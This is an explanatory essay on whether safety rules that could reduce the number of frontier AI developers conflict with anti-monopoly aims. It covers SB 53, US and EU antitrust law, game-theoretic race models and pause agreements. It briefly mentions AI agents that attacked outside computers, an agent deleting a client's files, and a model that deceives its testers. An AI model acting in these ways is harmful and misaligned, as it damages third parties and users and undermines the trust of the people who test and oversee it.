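# Anti-monopoly language and the case for fewer frontier AI developers

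## The two aims and where they seem to conflict

Some people who campaign for rules against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) also attack the power of large technology companies. Yet some of the rules they support could leave fewer companies able to build the most capable AI systems, and critics call this inconsistent.

The two aims collide when AI companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. On 15 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told an audience at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask Washington for both at the same time. The FTC is one of the two agencies that enforce US federal antitrust law, which prohibits monopolisation and agreements that restrain competition. According to CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson offered this as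 a personal opinion and named no company, though days earlier the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops AI models, had asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace with its rivals. Ferguson reasoned that regulation keeps newcomers out of a market and an exemption lets the firms already in it act together. But someone more worried about the technology than about the companies might well want both measures too. Regulation would cover developers who would not slow down by themselves, and an exemption would let the others agree on a pace.

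### Frontier developers and the rules that would bind them

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators need a more precise definition, and California adopted one in 2025 in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A fixed number of operations becomes outdated quickly as computing gets cheaper, so a state department must review the definitions every year.

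Few organisations reach the frontier because getting there costs so much. A passage in the California Legislature's floor analysis of the bill put spending on the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, adds that the inputs come from a handful of suppliers. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, and three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud computing. A developer also has to pay for a training run before it earns anything from the model, which favours firms that already have many customers or a rich backer.

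A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, while others keep the weights closed and sell access to the model. Open weights appeal to people worried about concentration because they put a strong model in the hands of people who could never have paid to train it. But publishing the weights also ends the developer's control, and Asawa and Gonzalez point out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) that nobody yet has a way to enforce safeguards on a model after its weights are out. They also doubt that open weights alone would solve concentration, since somebody still has to pay for the training and the return on giving the model away is uncertain.

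Compute governance means rules that act on AI through chips and data centres, such as export limits on chips or a duty to report very large training runs. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is a mild example. Compute governance depends on the concentration that the OECD describes, because a regulator who wants to find every very large training run has only a few chip and cloud companies to ask. An antitrust lawyer sees the same short list of suppliers as a problem to solve, but having more suppliers would make compute governance harder.

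A cap on the number of projects would go further than licences or compute thresholds, which may reduce the number of developers as a side effect. One government, or several by treaty, would allow only a fixed number of organisations, at the extreme just one, to train models beyond a set level. Because a cap limits the number of developers deliberately, it is the hardest of these proposals to reconcile with a dislike of monopoly.

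### Antitrust law and what its champions want

The core of US antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first two sections cover different conduct, and section 1 covers agreements. It outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", although the courts have long read this to mean only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal whatever the justification, according to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws. If two frontier developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months, section 1 would be their first legal problem. Customers as well as prosecutors can sue, and customers can claim triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI.

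Section 2 covers monopolisation, but a company may legally have a monopoly and charge high prices. According to the FTC's guidance on single firms, it breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods. *The Morality of Monopolization Law*, a law review article, quotes the Supreme Court's test from *United States v. Grinnell Corp.*, which requires a plaintiff to show that a firm has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". So a frontier developer would have done nothing illegal if it ended up alone because its models were better than everyone else's, but it might have broken the law if it got there by shutting its rivals out of the market.

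A firm that loses under the Sherman Act does not necessarily shrink. In April 2025 a federal court found that Google had violated both sections in the market for online advertising tools. In September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judge declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange and imposed rules of conduct instead. The act does not specify how many firms a market should have. It also cannot be used against a statute of Congress that only large firms can afford to obey, because passing a law is neither an agreement between companies nor an act of monopolisation, so anyone who thinks a licensing law would entrench the incumbents has to win that argument politically.

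The FTC says the antitrust laws protect competition for the benefit of consumers, so that businesses keep prices down and quality up. By that measure, the market for AI models looks healthy. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. The cost of getting work done may still rise, though, because AI agents process much more text per task.

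The anti-monopoly movement consists of lawyers, economists and campaigners who believe that concentrated corporate power harms the economy and democracy. Their concerns go beyond prices and include who controls the direction of a technology. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra raised this concern early, arguing in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (2024) that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were extending their power into AI through their control of computing and data and their stakes in the most successful start-ups. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, another $1 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. These investments did not formally give Microsoft control, so no merger filing followed, but in her view such partnerships give the investor an early look at research and perhaps a say in its direction.

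Another concern is fairness between businesses. *The Morality of Monopolization Law* finds implicit ideas of unfair conduct throughout the case law and urges the FTC to restrict, among other things, pricing below cost. On that view, a low price can itself be the offence if a wealthy firm uses it to drive out a rival. Another long-standing suspicion is that monopoly makes people complacent. *Chapter IV. Monopolizing Conduct*, from a legal handbook, quotes the 1945 *Alcoa* judgment on the belief that unchallenged economic power "deadens initiative, discourages thrift and depresses energy". The movement's political worry is that a large enough company can shape the rules meant to bind it. This is called regulatory capture, and it is close to what Ferguson suspected.

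### The charge of inconsistency

Critics of safety advocates make at least three different accusations on this subject, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The personal version of the criticism is that the same speaker condemns concentration and then asks for rules that would increase it. To support this charge, a critic needs both statements from one person or group and has to show that the rule would increase the same kind of concentration the speaker condemned. Ferguson's remark is not an example, because he thought the companies were acting in their own interest and did not accuse anyone of betraying anti-monopoly principles.

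In one version of the argument, safety rules reduce the number of competitors, whatever anyone intended, because large firms can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Asawa and Gonzalez accept that the leading AI companies may be acting in good faith, but think their safety arguments could still be used to push for regulation that limits competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recalled a long history of other industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

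Whether a particular rule has this effect depends a good deal on its drafting. The California legislature stated in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a start-up that trains below the compute threshold escapes the act's main duties. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, the bill's revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, and a requirement for independent audits was dropped, to meet opponents' objections. The accusation is weak against a law like this, but it would be much stronger against a licence that every developer had to obtain before training a model. The legislature conceded, however, that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Extending the rules to those companies would impose the burden that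 the drafters had tried to avoid.

In the coalition version of the conflict, groups can share a slogan against Big Tech while one wants many small developers, another wants nobody to train models past a certain capability, and a third wants a single public project. SB 53 had three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality and corporate power, and Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on the risks of AI. The bill paired safety duties with plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, so each sponsor could find something to support without contradicting itself. Such an alliance comes under strain when a bill has to settle whether its rules cover small developers and open weights. The partners may then find that they never agreed on what the market should look like.

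### Number, power and accountability

Much of the argument merges three quantities: how many developers there are, how powerful each one is, and to whom each answers.

Even the number of developers depends on what is counted. The OECD found 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also counted the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, which consists of the models with the best performance available at their price. That number rose from 2 to 8 over three years. A cheap model of middling ability can be on that frontier, so some of the eight may not be frontier developers in the sense used above. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted 12 or more companies with a written framework for managing the risks of frontier models. A critic who predicts that a rule will leave only a few developers ought to say which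 of these counts the prediction starts from.

The number of developers does not directly determine how much market power they have. The OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic but finds that a model stays on the economic frontier for only a few months before a better or cheaper one replaces it. Developers who keep overtaking one another have less power over their customers than a single unchallenged firm would. They also buy from the same few chip and cloud companies, and Caffarra warned that no amount of competition among products built on AI models would remove market power further up the supply chain.

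Accountability requires duties and someone able to enforce them. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties would be the same however many frontier developers California had. Elsewhere in the United States, developers have few binding duties so far. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and lists state laws that have yet to take effect, including New York's, which begins in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

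The three need not move together. While the OECD's counts were rising, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the leading models had become nearly indistinguishable in performance and that frontier developers were disclosing less, so having more rivals had not brought more openness.

Suppose a campaigner says that a handful of companies have too much power over AI, and then supports a strict licence. She has contradicted herself if her complaint was that there are too few companies. If her complaint was that the companies answer to nobody, a licence is a sensible request, but she would still have to explain what happens once it is granted, because a licensed developer with few rivals may become so important to the government that the government hesitates to punish it.

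### Who is speaking

Critics often build their case by quoting one kind of speaker against another, such as a chief executive who asks for regulation and an advocacy group that denounces Big Tech, as though both belonged to one camp. Caffarra sorted the debate of early 2024 by speaker and found six separate narratives. Industry insiders and prominent inventors of the technology warned that AI might go rogue, while academics and ethicists dismissed that warning and talked about inequality, discrimination and disinformation.

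Companies disagree among themselves as well. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to let the developers discuss safety, and that a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, attacked Anthropic's request as an attempt by incumbents to shape the rules. Politicians answer to voters and may speak only for themselves, as Ferguson did when he left AI policy to the president. Advocacy groups have no model to sell and gain no market share from a licence. So while it is reasonable to suspect self-interest when Anthropic asks for regulation, suspecting advocacy groups of it requires separate evidence, such as money from the companies that stand to benefit.

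## The argument that more competitors make a more dangerous race, from 2013

The argument for having fewer frontier developers is more than a decade old and began with academics rather than companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by skimping on precautions. It finds that adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. This gives safety advocates a reason to want fewer developers, even if they dislike large companies.

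### The 2013 model

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and only the winner's AI matters. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

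A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, the loss a team suffers when another team wins safely. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a larger µ means that skill counts for more compared with corner-cutting. Abandoning safety gains a team at most one point in the race, which matters a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and very little if they range from 0 to 10.

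Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The easiest case to work through is the one in which every team knows every team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

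With µ = 1 and e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. If n teams are placed at random between 0 and 1, the average distance between the top two is 1/(n + 1), so the average risk of disaster is n/(n + 1), or 0.67 for two teams and 0.83 for five. The paper's general formula, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is no larger than e, gives the same numbers.

The weaker teams in this race never come close to winning. They matter only because adding teams tends to narrow the gap between first and second. Ten teams with one far ahead would be safer than two that were evenly matched. By this reasoning, Stanford's finding that the leading models now perform almost equally well is more worrying than the number of developers.

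The risk also depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each has a 1/n chance of winning, and the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(en). If each knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(en − e + 1). In both cases 1 is again the ceiling. With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
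|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only their own | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In the bottom row, halving the enmity among five fully informed teams reduces the risk from 0.83 to 0.67, as much as cutting the number of teams from five to two. Advocates of fewer developers rarely mention this result. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging into joint projects, and only merging reduces the number of teams.

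Adding a team does not always raise the risk. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions whenever µ is at least e times the number of teams, so at µ = 2 and e = 0.5 the risk is zero with two, three or four teams. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for a lot, more teams can even make the race safer. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. However, "Racing to the Precipice" describes splitting teams up as useful only in very specific situations, and frontier developers know something about one another's capability because they can try out one another's released models.

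### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers could be more dangerous even if none of them wants to beat the others. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, considered a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on her own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, because only the most optimistic member has to decide in favour of it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winning bidder has probably paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

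Suppose releasing a certain model would be a serious mistake, and each developer able to build it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases it is 14 per cent with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and 54 per cent with fifteen.

The risk grows this quickly only if developers make their errors independently. Developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, and if all their errors came from one flawed test, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 5 per cent however many developers there were. If each developer also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly holding back something useful, a lone developer would withhold it one time in 20, while three independent developers would all withhold it about once in 8,000 times. So the curse is a good argument against having many independent developers only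 where a wrong release does far more harm than a wrong refusal. That is plausible when a release could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but much less so for an ordinary product.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the theory, notes that the people who proposed it conceded that historical experience does not clearly support their remedy, a principle of conforming to the group's view. Reducing the number of actors is also only one way to lift the curse. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists a group decision procedure, deliberation before acting, and a norm of deferring to the others, none of which shrinks the group.

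### When the race has no finish line

The 2013 race ends with one winner however many teams enter, so competition leads to monopoly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all profits.

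The firms see each other's progress and can respond to it, so one may slow down because it expects the other to do the same. Whether this works depends on how dangerous an all-out race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single effective hazard rate. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, the firms can sustain either a safe pace or a full-speed race. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at a hazard rate of 0.9 both firms would prefer a safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

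Fudenberg and Koh's result contradicts the 2013 finding that ignorance makes a race safer. In the middle range, a firm that can hide its newest model before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival notices, and hiding it for long enough makes the safe pace impossible to sustain. The teams in the 2013 model chose once and could not respond to each other, so learning that a rival was close could only lead them to take more risks. However, Fudenberg and Koh studied only two firms, and their result does not show that ten could restrain one another as easily.

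The 2013 model also assumes that a losing team's AI can do no harm. According to a discussion under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, if a loser's unsafe AI can also cause a disaster, mutual pausing can be the only equilibrium, because winning no longer protects anyone. This removes some of the motive for racing, but it also makes every additional developer another source of danger, which strengthens the case for keeping the number small.

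### Safety that pays and customers who leave

In the score c − s, each unit of safety subtracts a unit of speed. Readers discussing the paper on LessWrong, under the title *AI Arms Race*, objected that a team's system may need some kinds of safety to work at all. Competition would then push safety down only to the level that the product needs. Other precautions do take time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

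Customers might also punish a careless developer, but the 2013 model has no customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats safety as something firms invest in because it affects their profits. In a simplified version of its model, each firm's investment does not depend on what the others invest, so firms do not lead one another to take fewer precautions, as they do in the 2013 race. However, the model's welfare measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so it cannot show that firms invest enough.

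Customers also have little reason to react to harm that falls on other people. In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha made this point about the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in the summer of 2026. The victims were third parties, so customers' choices don't reflect the harm done to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies also have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Customer pressure therefore weakens the race argument for everyday failures, such as an agent that deletes a client's files, but does little to weaken it for catastrophes.

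### Adding a regulator, or another developer

The most direct comparison between having fewer developers and having a rule for all of them comes from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. Going slower gives safety research time to accumulate, but it may cost the developer a commercial prize. With N developers, each will accept another month's delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

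Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own fraction of the shared danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In the paper's main example, the sum is 5.0 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. A rule set for the whole industry's benefit would accept the month for just r, which is 0.25 per cent.

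| Situation in Gan's main example | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 81% |
| Three racing, with κ halved | 49% |
| Three, one of which slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| Three, under a common rule that may add up to 12 months | 47% |
| Three, under a common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

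More developers do mean more danger here, so the 2013 result holds. But a rule that binds all three developers reduces the danger far more than removing one of them, so a person could accept the whole race argument and still oppose any reduction in the number of developers. However, the 6 per cent requires a rule that leaves 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research and stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, which is close to a halt. A rule that can add at most a year to that period does only slightly better than removing one developer.

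The rule's effect also depends on what it restricts. If every developer had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk from three racing developers would fall only to 54 per cent, because they would take computing power from customers and race harder. Gan found that developers would slow down without any rule if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and foreign rivals can read it too.

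These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. The example therefore assumes a fast race from the start. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4 per cent, but the gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

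Another simplification is that each new developer brings its own computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divided a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Adding firms still moved resources from safety to speed and raised the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, would end in disaster. The argument therefore does not depend on newcomers bringing extra computing power.

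Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous depends on what the newcomers want. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that consolidation can improve matters in some circumstances, but so can adding a competitor, if it is a cautious public developer. This cannot happen in the 2013 model because every team has the same motives, so an extra team always joins the race.

### Races between two states

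*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe would hurt leader and follower equally, so its size makes no difference when a player compares leading with following. Fear of being second can then start a race even when racing has negative value for both players. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and expects the effect to hold for any number of players. If so, reducing the number of developers from ten to two would not by itself remove the effect.

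Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Their paper is a preprint without peer review. In it, two states can each race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their choices depend on four quantities:

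- the capability gap between the two states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing
- the cost of losing control, in multiples of the value of a safe win
- the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all

The result is four kinds of race. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Trust" both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, each because pausing is in its own interest.

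Under the paper's formulas, with the winner's advantage at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, two equally capable states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between that ratio and about 8.9, they are in the Trust game, and above 8.9 both pause. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The main change from 2013 is that there is no upper limit on how bad a disaster can be. In the earlier model, a disaster could never be worse than a hated rival's victory, so a team with e = 1 had nothing more to lose by risking one.

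When the gap is wide, the leader is more willing to pause and the laggard is less willing. At the widest gap, the laggard keeps racing until the cost of losing control reaches about 4.2, compared with 1.6 when the two are level. The later paper also predicts that additional players would leave less room for a pause, but it takes this from the 2013 paper, so the prediction is not independent support for having fewer developers.

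Katzke and Futerman had already described the race between states as a problem of trust in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They also warned that even a fully controlled superintelligence could concentrate enough power to destroy liberal democracy, a danger that an anti-monopoly campaigner would recognise. Sarah Kreps disagrees that slower development is safer. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, so faster development could make relations more stable. None of the race models above includes such misjudgement, so they cannot be used to rule out her argument.

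### Race games with real players

All these models assume that players calculate well. Simulation games use real people as the players, and the best documented is *Intelligence Rising*, which its designers began developing in 2018. Participants play four or more governments and technology companies, such as China, the United States, Google or Tencent, in conditions resembling a race to advanced AI. The lessons in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. The facilitators had watched many people play, but their impressions are not a controlled comparison and cannot show whether a game with six players goes worse than one with four.

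Experiments allow that kind of control but are less realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose in each round between a safe move that took them one step forward and an unsafe move that took them one and a half. Appetite for risk did not by itself explain the unsafe moves. People also reacted to what their opponent had done, to their own early choices and to the fear of falling behind. This supports the psychology behind the 2013 model, in which developers neglect safety more when a rival is close.

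However, the designers decide how tempting the unsafe move is. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a two-company race with a prize of 100 for the winner. In each round, a company earned 2.4 for an unsafe move against a safe opponent and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1.0 or 0.6. Unsafe play was therefore always better in the short run, and two unsafe companies earned more per round than two safe ones. The deterrent was a risk that grew with a company's own unsafe moves, rather than a catastrophe that strikes everybody.

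A game can show whether people give in to a temptation that a model predicts and which ways out they overlook, but not how likely a real catastrophe is, because the designers chose the odds. Researchers could test the effect of extra competitors by running the same race with two, three and ten companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* includes rules for more than two companies, but its players were language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people do.

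## What antitrust law lets rival developers agree on, from 2019

Developers in a race could agree to slow down together without reducing the number of developers, which should appeal to safety advocates who dislike monopoly. But antitrust law is strictest about agreements between competitors to hold back a product.

### Early proposals for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, described safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would gain if everyone took care but each is tempted to take less. They compared what a company expects to gain from being careful with what it expects to gain from cutting corners, given how likely its rival is to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 4 if both companies are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 3 if only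 it cuts corners, and 1 if both cut corners. Being careful is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If the company would gain 5 instead of 3 from cutting corners alone, cutting corners is the better choice however much it trusts its rival.

Askell and colleagues therefore looked for ways to build trust and reduce the gain from cheating. They proposed correcting mistaken beliefs about risks and rivals, doing research together, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to high standards. One of their precedents was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants. It has a better reputation than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator backs it with real penalties. They mentioned antitrust law only briefly, as a condition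 joint research would have to meet. They also noted that the public sometimes gains when companies fail to cooperate, as in a price war.

O'Keefe (2021) devoted a paper to the legal problem, *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, which first circulated in 2020. He proposed that AI engineers put a ban on building unsafe AI into the ethics code of a professional body, as doctors and lawyers do with their own rules. He thought there was a respectable argument for judging the ban by the more lenient of the two main antitrust tests, but he did not claim that it would win in court.

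Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation under European Union law. Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(3) exempts some whose benefits make up for the harm. Most of the analysis concerns exchanges of information, joint standards and the "Assist Clause" in OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Hua and Belfield thought that careful drafting could keep these arrangements from causing serious legal problems. But fines for a breach can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The rules also apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU, so an agreement permitted in the United States could still break EU law.

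### How an American court would judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A company that pauses on its own has not made one, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

If there is an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without studying their effects. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. The court then weighs the benefits against the harm.

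The doctrine of ancillary restraints can exempt an agreement from the per se rule if the companies are doing something productive together and the restriction is reasonably necessary for it. Two developers that test each other's unreleased models might promise not to use what they learn in their own products. The promise restrains competition, but without it neither would hand over its model. A bare promise to release nothing for six months serves no joint project, so lawyers would call it a "naked" restraint.

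An agreement between rivals that escapes the per se rule can still be illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still struck the limits down.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is an obstacle to defending agreements between competitors on safety grounds. The society's ethics code barred engineers from bidding against one another on price, and the society argued that low bids lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing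 the statute. O'Keefe noted that the engineers' argument closely resembles the case for agreements not to race, and cited the 2013 race model as an example. A developer that defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would be repeating an argument the Court has rejected.

The 1978 ruling still allows rules that help competition work. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a dentists' code restricting advertisements of low prices deserved a full hearing under the rule of reason. Patients find it hard to judge dental work, and a ban on misleading advertisements might help them. AI engineers also know much more than their clients about whether a system is safe. O'Keefe concluded that a ban on building unsafe AI might get the same hearing if a professional body issued it, it did not directly set prices or output, and it corrected a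 market failure such as this gap in knowledge. He also relied on a 1983 ruling about the American Medical Association, which had discouraged doctors from working with chiropractors. The association escaped the per se rule but eventually lost the case.

On O'Keefe's reading of the dentists' case, the benefits of such a rule must also reach the consumers of the product, so the danger that unsafe AI poses to everyone else does not count. Felstead (2026), a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, is a little more hopeful in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggesting that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But O'Keefe had to leave harm to outsiders out of his argument, so a court would need to depart from the older cases to accept Felstead's.

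### Four agreements, from the safest to the riskiest

Developers run the least antitrust risk when they warn one another about security flaws and attacks. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a September 2026 briefing on Mondaq, the statement covers technical information, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it, not prices, costs, output or business plans. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress added an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The act has an expiry date, so the exemption depends on renewal.

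These protections cover a warning that criminals are using a model to break into computers fairly well, but they may not cover a warning that a model deceives its testers, because that concerns the model's behaviour and not an attack on a computer system. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Few details of how the agreement works are public.

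Joint safety testing carries somewhat more risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may be why they did not exchange unreleased ones. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model may learn what the rival will sell next and when, and two companies that know this about each other can compete less aggressively without discussing it.

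The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint testing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, including in cases under similar state laws. Companies that notify the federal agencies can also limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. The act covers research, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks that jointly designed safety tests would probably qualify. The companies would need a contract, though, because the act protects only those who make or carry out a contract.

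The act does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a product. It could therefore protect two developers that test a model together, but not an agreement between them to keep the model off the market if it fails.

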